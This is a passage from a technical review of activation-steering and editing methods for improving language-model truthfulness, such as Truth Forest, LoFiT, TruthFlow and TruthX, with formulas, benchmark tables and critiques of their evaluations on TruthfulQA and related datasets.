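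Here $y_i$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $p_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\theta_k \cdot z_i)$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is true, given the head's output $z_i$. The first term rewards correct classification. The $\lambda$ term is zero when the new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, though with $\lambda = 0.05$ the loss only encourages this and does not enforce it. The $\mu$ term keeps the weights small.

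Later probes classify less well, so the method gives them less weight when it combines the directions:

$$\Theta = \sum_{k} e^{-k}\,\theta_k$$

It scales the result to length one and adds $\alpha\sigma\Theta$ to the head's output, just as ITI adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$. Chen and colleagues used three directions, with weights of about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. If the three are at right angles, $\Theta$ is only about 21 degrees from the first probe's direction. Each selected head therefore still gets one fixed shift, and most of it comes from a single probe.

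The method's other component, Random Peek, changes where the training vectors come from:

1. Take a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and its label $y$.
2. Draw a cut point $c$ at random between 1 and the number of tokens in $A$.
3. Run the model on $Q$ followed by the first $c$ tokens of $A$.
4. Record every head's output at the last of these tokens, with the label $y$.

For example, the false answer "You will have seven years of bad luck" might be cut to "You will have" and keep the label "false". Those three words are not yet true or false. To separate them from the start of a true answer, a probe has to use the question, the choice of opening words, or whatever the model has already computed about how to continue. Probing a shortened answer is closer to the situation during generation, when the rest of the answer doesn't exist yet.

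### Token position or number of directions?

The two components can be compared on LLaMA-7B, which scored 29.6% on True\*Info without editing. The table is based on the assumption that the test of Random Peek alone used one probe direction per head.

| Direction added to each head | Last token (%) | Random Peek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 34.1 | 49.7 |
| Three nearly orthogonal probes | 36.7 | 50.2 |
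| Mass-mean | 42.1 | 63.2 |

Random Peek adds 13 to 21 points in every row. Using three probes instead of one adds 2.6 points with the last token but only 0.5 with Random Peek. The best result also comes from a single direction per head. On this evidence, token position matters much more than the number of directions.

A separate test varied the number of directions over a range of settings. The average score rose from 37.2% with one direction to 41.1% with three, then fell to 37.5% with six. Going from one direction to three also raised the KL divergence from 0.12 to 0.35, so some of the small gain may come from disturbing the model more. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) suggests another reason to be cautious about adding probes. Probes fitted by least squares without regularisation put much of their weight on low-variance noise, and changing the model's vectors along those directions doesn't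 move its output faithfully.

The gap between 50.2% and 63.2% is harder to interpret because the directions weren't compared at equal strength. The orthogonal version ran at $\alpha = 10$ with a KL divergence of 0.05, and the mass-mean version ran at $\alpha = 15$ with a KL divergence of 0.36. The comparison between 42.1% and 63.2% is fairer, since both used mass-mean directions at $\alpha = 15$, but the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 82%. With only 5% of the questions available for training, Truth Forest's lead over ITI shrank to 1.3 percentage points (41.5% against 40.2%).

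Refusals also explain part of the main result for Llama-2-7B. The share of true answers rose from 40.8% to 74.5%, but True\*Info rose only from 37.5% to 56.0%, because the share of informative answers dropped from about 92% to 75%. Questions in one TruthfulQA category describe a lesser-known person who shares a first name with a celebrity. Before editing, the chat version of Llama-2 usually named the celebrity. After editing, 14 of its 23 answers in this category went from false to true, and most of those 14 were "I have no comment".

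### Signals from the question and signals from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for the effect of position. Using 12 models and four question sets, they trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was false, then investigated what information the probes relied on.

Their main experiment stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, so it must have depended on information flowing from the question. They call these answers question-anchored. The prediction stayed the same for the others, which they call answer-anchored.

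Two further tests supported the division. When they swapped in the subject of an unrelated question, which made a correct answer wrong, the probe's prediction changed much more often in the question-anchored cases than in the answer-anchored ones. When they ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's output hardly changed in the answer-anchored cases, so the probe can classify those answers without the question.

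An answer-anchored signal is useful for detection but much less useful for steering. When generation starts, there is no answer text to read, so a steering direction has to favour one continuation over another given the question. A direction learned at the end of finished answers probably mixes this question-based signal with the answer-anchored one. Random Peek includes many positions where little of the answer exists, so it may shift the mix towards the question-based signal. This would explain the results in the table above, though Luo and colleagues studied detection and didn't steer any model.

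However, they found the same division when they probed the token just before the answer's key word, so even an answer's opening can carry a signal that doesn't depend on the question. True answers in TruthfulQA often open with a denial, so a direction learned from answers cut short could encode that the answer is about to debunk a claim. That would fit the results for Random Peek with mass-mean directions, which raised the share of true answers by 47 points over the unedited model but MC1 by less than 6. A more direct test would be to learn one direction from question-anchored examples and another from answer-anchored ones, then compare them as steering vectors.

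Question-anchored answers were also more accurate than answer-anchored ones and concerned better-known people and things. If steering relies on the question-anchored signal, it should work best on facts the model has learned well.

Results from a different task give some support for the importance of token position. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that when the prompt contradicts the model's memorised knowledge, steering at the question's last token generally gives stronger control than steering at the answer's last token.

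### More accurate probes

Random Peek changes which heads are edited as well as the directions. Only 40% of its top 48 heads were also in the top 48 when the probes used the last token. Some of its gain may therefore come from editing better heads.

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (NL-ITI; Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) also changed both the directions and the choice of heads. It replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect patterns that no single direction captures. It used the network only to rank heads, and the steering vectors are still averages. It also averaged each head's output over the last four tokens of the answer for the probes and the last six for the steering vectors.

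On Llama-2-7B-Chat with example questions in the prompt, MC1 was 33.5% without editing, 36.4% with ITI and 50.2% with NL-ITI. NL-ITI's score fell to 43.0% without the nonlinear probe and to 40.8% with a single token, so the choice of tokens again made a large difference. But Hoscilowicz and colleagues chose the numbers of tokens by comparing MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, which may have inflated the result. A later comparison in *TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) didn't reproduce the gain. On the same model, NL-ITI scored 31.3%, slightly below the 32.0% without editing.

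A more accurate probe doesn't guarantee better steering. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), replacing a linear probe with a more powerful one raised the accuracy of detecting truth from about 78% to 84%, but the share of a set of school maths problems that the steered model solved fell from 82.9% to 82.2%. Probe accuracy can also fail to distinguish between heads. *RealControlBench* (2026) applied ITI to instruction following and found that hundreds of heads tied for the top score, so the choice of which 48 heads to edit depended on how the software broke ties.

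### Ranking heads by learned codes

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ITI's mass-mean vectors and focuses on finding better heads. For each head, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the head's output and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder splits the compressed vector into eight pieces and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 32 vectors, so every output becomes a sequence of eight codes. An extra training term brings the codes of answers with the same label closer together.

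Two small sequence models then learn which code strings are typical of true answers and which of false ones. The score of an answer with code string $\kappa$ is

$$r(\kappa) = \log p_{\text{true}}(\kappa) - \log p_{\text{false}}(\kappa)$$

A head's rank depends on how often a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The method edits the top 48 heads and shifts the higher-ranked ones more strongly.

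One experiment isolates the choice of heads by giving every head the same editing strength. The unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat had an MC1 of 28.5%. Editing the ten best heads raised this to 31.4% with ITI's ranking and 37.6% with REAL's, so the better ranking added about 6 points. When both methods edited all 1,024 heads, both scored 17.8%, as expected if they differ only in which heads they choose.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look more dramatic:

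| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | True (%) | Info (%) | True*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.1 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 40.2 |
| ITI | 57.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| REAL | 80.6 | 39.8 | 32.1 | 44.4 |

Compared with the unedited model, REAL gains 15 points on True\*Info and 4 on MC1. Most of the True\*Info gain comes from more informative answers, since the share of true answers rose by less than 5 points. REAL's gains over ITI are larger because ITI made the model worse. True\*Info is 32.1% with REAL and 14.8% with ITI, and the improvement of up to 81.5% over ITI reported in the paper's abstract is the MC1 result for this model.

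Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on Qwen because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value vectors. Their informativeness scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, rated only 5% of the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers informative, while GPT-4 rated 90% informative in the TruthFlow experiments. Comparisons within either paper may still be valid, but the scores can't be compared across papers.

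Even a well-chosen head may need a better vector. In *LocUS*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out that the average difference between two sets of examples includes every way in which they differ, whichever head it comes from. They restrict the vector to directions that affect the probability of selected words. On Mistral-7B, choosing heads by their method cut a toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.003. With the restriction added, the score fell only to 0.020, but the edit did less damage to the text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) of 8.2 instead of 13.0. They tested toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy; for truth, it is less obvious which words to select.

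### Learning the vector by training

In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) train the vectors directly. They first freeze the model and give each head a vector of scaling factors $A$, which changes its output from $z$ to $(1 + A)\odot z$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. They train these factors on the task, with a penalty that favours small values, and select the heads where $A$ ends up largest. They then discard the scaling and train a vector $v$ for each selected head, changing its output to $z + v$.

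For TruthfulQA they use direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the true answer more probable relative to the false one. The result has the same form as ITI, a constant vector added to a few heads. For Llama-2-7B that means 32 heads with 128 numbers each. The two methods differ only in how they find the heads and the numbers, and Yin and colleagues also tested their trained vectors on heads chosen in other ways:

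| Heads | Vectors | Llama-2-7B, MC1 (%) | Gemma-7B, MC1 (%) | Llama-2-13B, MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.4 | 31.5 | 29.1 |
| ITI's choice | Mass-mean | 33.4 | 29.7 | 32.7 |
| Random | Trained | 46.6 | 55.2 | 54.3 |
| ITI's choice | Trained | 57.1 | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| LoFiT's choice | Trained | 58.1 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

Replacing mass-mean vectors with trained ones on the heads that ITI's ranking selects adds 24 to 27 points. Using LoFiT's choice of heads instead adds at most 4 more. Trained vectors on randomly chosen heads beat ITI on all three models.

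MC1 overstates the difference, because the training rewards almost exactly what MC1 measures, which is ranking true answers above false ones. But LoFiT also does better when the model writes its own answers. On Llama-2-7B, True\*Info was 33.1% without editing, 42.6% with ITI and 58.9% with LoFiT. Training on TruthfulQA also did not harm the chat version of this model on TriviaQA, where it scored 76.5% without editing, 72.7% with ITI and 76.7% with LoFiT. Unlike ITI, however, LoFiT has to train its vectors by gradient descent.

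These results are consistent with REAL's if the choice of heads matters mainly when the vectors are crude. REAL's ranking of heads added about 6 points with mass-mean vectors. With LoFiT's trained vectors, it raised MC1 on Llama-2-7B only from 58.1% to 59.6%. A mass-mean vector describes how a head's output differs between true and false answers, whether or not later layers use that difference. Training adjusts the vector according to its effect on the final prediction, so it can produce a useful vector even for a poorly chosen head.

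### A different vector for each question

All the methods described so far add the same vectors for every question. Wang and colleagues plotted the difference between the vectors for a true and a false answer to each question in two dimensions. Many of these differences followed the general trend, but others pointed elsewhere, sometimes against it. A fixed vector would shift the model's activations the wrong way on those questions.

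Their method, TruthFlow, predicts a vector for each question. It works on the residual stream in one middle layer. For a training question $q$, let $h_q$ be the vector at the question's last token, and let $d_q$ be the average vector over the tokens of a true answer minus the average over those of a false one. The method trains a network $f$ to move from $h_q$ to $d_q$ in a straight line:

$$u_t = (1-t)\,h_q + t\,d_q \qquad\qquad f(t, u_t) \approx d_q - h_q$$

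To predict a correction for a new question, the method starts at $h_q$ and follows $f$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. It then projects this correction onto the 10 to 20 main directions of the training corrections, to remove detail unrelated to truth, and adds the result at every token.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TruthFlow raised True\*Info from 48.0% to 61.2%, while ITI reached 49.3%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthFlow raised the score from 44.6% to 54.9%, while ITI lowered it to 43.1%. But these comparisons don't show that the gain comes from treating each question differently, because TruthFlow also edits a different part of the model than ITI does.

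Most of the gain depends on the projection. Without it, Llama-3 scored 48.2%, almost the same as with no editing, and Gemma-2-9B gained 6 points instead of 15. On Llama-3, then, the predicted vectors helped only after the method had removed much of what was specific to each question. The projected vectors still differ between questions, so they may do better than a fixed vector. Testing this would require adding the average correction at the same layer and tuning its strength.

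A network trained on a few hundred questions could learn to recognise questions that invite a myth, but it can't learn from them the answers to questions on other subjects. TruthFlow's gains outside TruthfulQA were small. Llama-3's True\*Info rose by 0.9 points on Natural Questions, 1.1 on TriviaQA, and 0.01 on HaluEval, a set of questions with false answers written by ChatGPT.

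## What does editing MLP outputs add?

ITI and most of its successors edit only attention heads. But in the standard account of fact recall, heads mostly select from information that MLPs in earlier layers have added to the subject's vector. If those MLPs don't add the right fact, the heads can't select it, and shifting their outputs may do little good. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) argues on these grounds that head-only methods are limited, and edits both attention-block outputs and MLP outputs. How much editing MLP outputs could add depends on how often the MLPs fail to supply the right fact.

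### Failures of MLPs and failures of heads

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to measure this. They gave three models about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is". For each wrong answer, they checked whether the right answer had appeared in any layer's MLP output at the last token of the subject. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to an internal vector and ranks every token in the vocabulary by the resulting score.

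If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed that the MLPs had retrieved it and that the heads in later layers had failed to pick it out. They called this error an *extraction hallucination*. If the answer never ranked that high, they attributed the error to the MLPs and called it an *enrichment hallucination*.

| | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
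|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly (%) | 49.7 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Errors from enrichment (%) | 22.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Errors from extraction (%) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 32.7 |

On this count, almost four fifths of Llama-2's errors occurred after the MLPs had retrieved the answer, which favours methods that edit heads. MLP failures dominated only in GPT-J. But these shares depend on the cutoff, and the top 1% is lenient. For Llama-2 it means the top 320 tokens, so an answer ranked 300th counts as retrieved. A stricter cutoff would attribute more errors to the MLPs. The logit lens is also least reliable in early layers, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and much of the enrichment takes place there.

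To test the division causally, they added random noise to the subject's embedding and kept the samples that moved the model from its wrong answer towards the right one. They then swapped one vector at a time between the noisy and original runs and measured how much each swap shifted the balance between the two answers. The vectors with the largest effect were mostly lower-layer MLP outputs for enrichment errors, and mostly upper-layer attention outputs, just before the answer, for extraction errors.

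In the noise experiment, 55% of the random disturbances in extraction cases put the right answer above the wrong one, compared with 14% in enrichment cases. This measure compares only those two answers, so the model might still have produced a third. Even so, many extraction errors seem so unstable that an arbitrary change can undo them, so a steering method should have to beat random edits of the same size.

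The two types also differ in how strongly the subject was associated with the right and wrong answers. In extraction cases, both associations were strong, but the one with the wrong answer was stronger. In enrichment cases, both were weak, as one would expect for obscure subjects. Yu and colleagues say the models were less certain in enrichment cases, but the entropy they report is lower for enrichment (4.54) than for extraction (4.76), which suggests the models were more certain.

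Their remedy retrains the model instead of editing vectors while it runs. For a question with right answer $y$ and the model's wrong answer $y'$, they add this term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\ell \in L_m} \log p_m^{\ell}(y) \;-\; \sum_{\ell \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{\ell}(y)}{p_a^{\ell}(y')}$$

Here $p_m^{\ell}$ and $p_a^{\ell}$ are the probabilities obtained by applying the logit lens to the MLP and attention outputs of layer $\ell$, and $L_m$ and $L_a$ are the chosen ranges of layers. The first sum trains the MLPs to retrieve the right answer, and the second trains attention to favour it over the wrong one.

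They trained on questions that the model had got wrong, then tested it on rewordings of those questions ("corrected" below) and on questions that it had originally got right ("kept"). The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Method | Natural Questions, corrected (%) | TruthfulQA, corrected (%) | Natural Questions, kept (%) | TruthfulQA, kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 36.8 | 91.7 | 97.9 |
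| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 | 44.1 | 82.3 | 96.5 |
| MEND (knowledge editing) | 39.8 | 33.7 | 86.9 | 40.5 |
| DoLa | 27.0 | 43.4 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the added term | 47.6 | 48.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

The added term corrected 4 to 6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning and did much less damage on Natural Questions. But the test questions are rewordings of the training questions, so the scores measure how well the model learned particular answers and give little evidence of its truthfulness on new questions. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the MLPs, because both sums were trained together.

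An enrichment error can occur because the weights don't contain the fact, or because they contain it but the MLPs failed to retrieve it. Editing MLP outputs during generation could help only in the second case, since no truth direction can supply a fact the weights don't contain. The logit lens can't distinguish the two cases.

### How TruthX computes an edit

TruthX starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false. It runs the model on each and keeps only the tokens that occur in both answers. For a TruthfulQA question about what some people can learn in their sleep, the true answer is "People cannot learn in their sleep" and the false one is "People can learn languages in their sleep", so the shared words are "People", "learn", "in", "their" and "sleep". The vector at "People" is the same in both runs, because a transformer's vector at a token depends only on that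 token and the text before it. From "learn" onwards, the vectors differ because the preceding words differ. Comparing the vectors at the same word, such as "sleep", removes most of the difference that would come from the words themselves.

At each shared token, TruthX records the attention-block output and the MLP output of every layer, which makes 64 vectors for a model with 32 layers. Call any one of them $x$. An auto-encoder maps $x$ to two codes. The truthful code $t$ should contain what separates true answers from false ones, and the semantic code $s$ should contain everything else. For a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, each code has 1,024 dimensions. A decoder $D$ combines them into a reconstruction:

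$$t = \text{TruthEnc}(x) \qquad s = \text{SemEnc}(x) \qquad x' = D(s, t)$$

Inside $D$, a small attention operation first mixes $t$ into $s$. It has nothing to do with the language model's own heads.

Training minimises the sum of three losses. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. The contrastive loss arranges the codes in each space. For a code $u$, a set $P$ of codes that should lie near it and a set $N$ that should lie far away, it is

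$$\text{CTR}(u, P, N) = -\log \frac{\sum_{p \in P} e^{\cos(u,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in P \cup N} e^{\cos(u,v)/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. In the truthful space, $P$ contains all codes with the same truth label, whatever the word. In the semantic space, $P$ contains only the code of the same token from the opposite answer, so the two occurrences of "sleep" move together and away from other words.

The editing loss trains the decoder for what it will have to do later. It swaps the truthful codes of the two occurrences of a token and requires each decoded vector to match the other occurrence:

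$$L_{\text{edit}} = \text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{false}},\, D(s_{\text{true}}, t_{\text{false}})\big) + \text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{true}},\, D(s_{\text{false}}, t_{\text{true}})\big)$$

After training, TruthX computes $\delta$, the mass-mean direction in the compressed truthful space. During generation, the method encodes the current vector $x$, shifts its truthful code both ways along $\delta$, decodes both versions, and adds the difference to $x$:

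$$\Delta = D(s,\, t + \delta) - D(s,\, t - \delta) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\Delta$$

Adding a difference to the original vector $x$, instead of replacing $x$ with a decoded vector, preserves details that the auto-encoder can't reconstruct.

TruthX edits only 10 of the 64 modules, which can be any mixture of attention blocks and MLPs. To choose them, it tests how well each module's held-out vectors can be classified as coming from true or false answers. Each vector is assigned to whichever group's average is nearer to its truthful code, and TruthX edits the 10 modules where this classification is most accurate.

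### Why the edit depends on the current vector

ITI adds the same vector to a head's output at every token. In TruthX, $\delta$ is constant but $\Delta$ is not, because the decoder is nonlinear. Suppose that each code has one dimension, that $D(s,t) = \max(0, s+t)$, and that $\delta = 1$. The edit is then

- $\max(0, 4) - \max(0, 2) = 2$ when $s + t = 3$
- $\max(0, 1) - \max(0, -1) = 1$ when $s + t = 0$
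- $\max(0, -2) - \max(0, -4) = 0$ when $s + t = -3$

With a linear decoder, the difference would be the same in all three cases. TruthX would then reduce to a constant shift for each module, which one could store in the bias terms as with ITI. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the two encoders and the decoder must run at all ten modules for every token. Their layers alone add roughly 6% to the multiplications in a 7-billion-parameter model.

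An edit that depends on the current vector can be larger where truthfulness makes more difference to the trained decoder's output, and its direction can vary from word to word.

### Results on TruthfulQA

Zhang and colleagues evaluated TruthX on TruthfulQA by two-fold cross-validation. For ITI and Truth Forest, they used the models and outputs that those projects had published. The scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

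| Method | True*Info (%) | MC1 (%) | True (%) | Info (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.90 | 34.64 | 36.96 | 86.29 |
| ITI | 32.44 | 34.64 | 41.74 | 77.72 |
| Truth Forest | 54.56 | 36.70 | 67.44 | 80.91 |
| TruthX | 65.45 | 54.22 | 72.95 | 89.72 |

TruthX doubled True\*Info, and refusals can't explain the gain because the share of informative answers rose too. It answered "I have no comment" or similar to 87 of the 817 questions, compared with 144 for Truth Forest and 187 for ITI. It also improved MC1 much more than Truth Forest or ITI did.

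However, Zhang and colleagues used an editing strength of 1.0 when the model wrote answers and 4.5 for multiple choice, so the table doesn't show a single edited model that reaches both of the best scores, 65% and 54%.

Some of the baseline scores also need to be read with care. The paper's scores for supervised fine-tuning (36.1%) and contrast-consistent search (33.4%) are the same as those Li and colleagues reported for the original LLaMA-7B, so they probably weren't measured on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its scores for Truth Forest differ a lot from those of Chen and colleagues, who measured 58.6% for the unedited chat model and 76.7% with Truth Forest, a gain of 18 points from a much higher starting point. The gain in the table above is 23 points, so the replication at least didn't understate Truth Forest's effect.

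Llama-2-7B-Chat is also the model on which TruthX worked best. Across 13 models, the gain in True\*Info averaged about 21 points but ranged from 2 (ChatGLM3-6B) to 34. Mistral-7B gained 8 points and its first instruction-tuned version gained 25, so the effect can differ greatly even between closely related models.

With only 40 questions, 30 for training and 10 for validation, TruthX reached 63.8%, 2 points less than with 408. An auto-encoder can't learn much about the world from 30 questions, so whatever it learns must be fairly simple and common to most of the benchmark.

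### What the direction changes

Reversing TruthX's edit, by subtracting $\Delta$ instead of adding it, lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 15.5%, which suggests that the edit changes how the model answers. Shifting the truthful code along random directions left MC1 at about 35%, as did shifting it along random directions at right angles to $\delta$. This is good evidence that $\delta$ affects the model's answers more than a random direction does, but the random control has a similar weakness to ITI's. It matches the size of the shift in the compressed space, and the decoder may turn a random shift there into a much smaller change in the model's own vectors.

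The reversed edit produces fanciful answers, rather than the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA that one would expect from an edit towards falsehood, such as that finding a penny brings good luck. The model answered that picking up a penny transports you "to a magical land of pennies and rainbows". Asked what we learn from a fact about vaccination, it replied that the vaccine has superpowers. The positive edit tends to produce long, qualified, encyclopaedic answers. The direction therefore seems to run from playful invention to sober caution, with truth as one part of the difference.

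Changing the manner of an answer doesn't always improve its content. Among the answers printed in the paper, some were right before the edit and wrong after it:

- The unedited model gave the date of Neil Armstrong's death as 25 August 2012. The edited one gave 5 August.
- Asked for a north-eastern US state named after an English county, the unedited model answered New Hampshire and the edited one New York.
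- Asked whether most of a set of numbers can be larger than the average, the unedited model correctly said yes. The edited one said no and gave a muddled explanation.

Some repairs also involve recall. For a question about a Boston basketball team based in Chestnut Hill, the edit changed the model's answer from "Boston Celtics" to "Boston College", which is correct. But the paper prints five questions whose answers are place names, and the edited model got none of them right.

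### A second test, and other datasets

The gain was much smaller when another group measured it. In their TruthFlow experiments, Wang and colleagues also ran TruthX on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | True (%) | Info (%) | True*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.39 | 90.22 | 44.56 | 32.03 |
| TruthX | 56.23 | 88.02 | 49.49 | 31.54 |

True\*Info rose by 5 points instead of 34, and MC1 fell by the equivalent of two questions out of 409. Part of the gap must come from the judge and the prompt, since the unedited model also scored 13 points higher than in the original paper. If Wang and colleagues used the editing strength for written answers in both tests, that could explain why MC1 didn't rise. TruthX did better than every other method they tried on this model, including their own, on a different measure that checks whether an answer's wording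 is closer to the true or the false reference answers. This is consistent with TruthX moving the model's style towards that of TruthfulQA's true answers.

Other groups can repeat the test but can't easily retrain the method. ICTNLP's *TruthX* code page provides trained auto-encoders for all 13 models and the code to run them, but Wang and colleagues note that the training code is missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to other questions by applying the auto-encoder trained on TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other benchmarks, all multiple-choice. In FACTOR, the model has to identify the factual continuation of a passage from news, expert or encyclopaedic text.

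| Dataset | Unedited (%) | ITI (%) | TruthX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

ITI lost between 11 and 13 points on each part of FACTOR, while TruthX lost nothing, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to leave the edit on all the time. But outside TruthfulQA, TruthX's improvements were about 1 point or less, except on Natural Questions, where it gained almost 5 points. It added 20 points to MC1 on TruthfulQA but only 0.04 points on TriviaQA, so its benefit is mostly specific to TruthfulQA.

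The auto-encoder is also specific to a family of models. Training it on Llama-2-7B raised the MC1 of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.6% to 45.7%, presumably because fine-tuning had changed the internal vectors only slightly. An auto-encoder trained on an instruction-tuned Mistral model, whose vectors are the same size, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 to 9.3%.

### MLPs or the auto-encoder?

Unlike ITI, TruthX edits MLP outputs and whole attention-block outputs, learns its direction in a compressed space, compares only shared tokens, and adapts the shift to the current vector. Any of these differences could be responsible for its higher scores.

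Removing parts of the method shows how much some of them contribute to MC1 on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Version | MC1 (%) | Gain over the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Full TruthX | 54.22 | 19.6 |
| Without the editing loss | 45.41 | 10.8 |
| With simple addition in place of the decoder's attention | 44.19 | 9.6 |
| Without the semantic space | 43.70 | 9.1 |
| With all tokens, not just shared ones | 41.62 | 7.0 |
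| Without the contrastive loss | 34.64 | 0.0 |

Each of these versions could still edit MLP outputs but lost at least 45% of the gain, so editing MLP outputs is far from enough on its own. The choice of tokens matters a great deal, as it did for Truth Forest and NL-ITI.

These ablations don't show whether access to the MLPs is necessary, because none of them used the same auto-encoder to edit ten attention blocks and no MLPs. The nearest evidence comes from probing and editing one module at a time. Probing accuracy was about the same for attention blocks and MLPs, and was highest in the middle layers for both. That gives no reason to think that MLPs contain a signal about truth that attention lacks. Editing one module has little effect on written answers. It raised True\*Info only to 35.7%, compared with 62.7% for five modules and 65.5% for ten, so comparing single modules can't show what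 editing both kinds together adds.

On current evidence, it's reasonable to credit much of the gain to the auto-encoder and its training data. The contribution from editing MLP outputs is unknown and could be zero.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, come closer to a fair comparison, since they apply one rule to both kinds of component. For each layer, they compute separate mass-mean directions for the attention-block output and the MLP output. They then score every head and every MLP neuron by the cosine between the direction $v$ and what that component adds to the residual stream on average:

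$$g = \cos(v,\, W\mu)$$

where $W$ is the component's output matrix and $\mu$ its average input. Components with a score near zero stay as they are. The others get a small, permanent change to $W$ that makes their output point more towards truth, and the change is larger for higher absolute scores.

In a search over separate editing budgets for heads and MLP neurons, the best settings for truthfulness mainly changed a small number of heads. The best settings for shortening a model's written reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers, so the method can find MLP edits when they are useful. The truthfulness test, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, only measured whether the model gave a true answer from TruthfulQA a higher probability than a false one. Still, it suggests that heads are the better target on that benchmark, where TruthX succeeded. The WACK study also found weak results for MLP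 edits, and *HACK* (2025) reports that steering heads reduced factual accuracy less than steering MLPs, attention blocks or the residual stream.

### Single neurons and features

Editing a whole MLP output may be too crude. The output is a sum over thousands of neurons, $m = \sum_j z_j w_j$, where $z_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed vector it writes. Perhaps only a few of these neurons are related to hallucination.

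*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that predict wrong answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they measured its share of the MLP output, $\|z_j w_j\| / \|m\|$, averaged over the tokens that state the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these shares, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights are the *H-Neurons*. In the six models tested, they made up less than 0.1% of all neurons.

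On new TriviaQA answers, half of them wrong, the classifier was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier using the same number of random neurons. It also mostly worked on biomedical questions and questions about things that don't exist, though for Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than chance on the latter.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, adopted misleading claims from the prompt, gave up correct answers when the user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Smaller factors had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to go along with a request, for example by inventing an answer. They consider simple suppression insufficient for controlling hallucination.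 None of these tests measures whether suppressing the neurons makes a model recall more facts.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) measured how suppressing H-Neurons affects accuracy. Gemma 3 4B had 9 H-Neurons among its 348,160 neurons, and these again predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the small drop wasn't specific to the H-Neurons.

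This doesn't quite refute the idea. The scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that replaced some invented answers with "I don't know" would not have scored any higher. Gao and colleagues also tuned their penalty partly to protect TriviaQA performance under suppression, while Cavus and colleagues used a fixed penalty. Counting false answers and refusals separately would resolve this.

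A harder problem is that 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma were strongly correlated, across three datasets, with neurons that the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, this kind of penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the sets overlapped only moderately, and a different penalty gave mostly different top-ranked neurons. A small set can therefore be enough to *detect* hallucinations even though the signal is spread over many neurons, but silencing that set leaves the rest of the signal in place.

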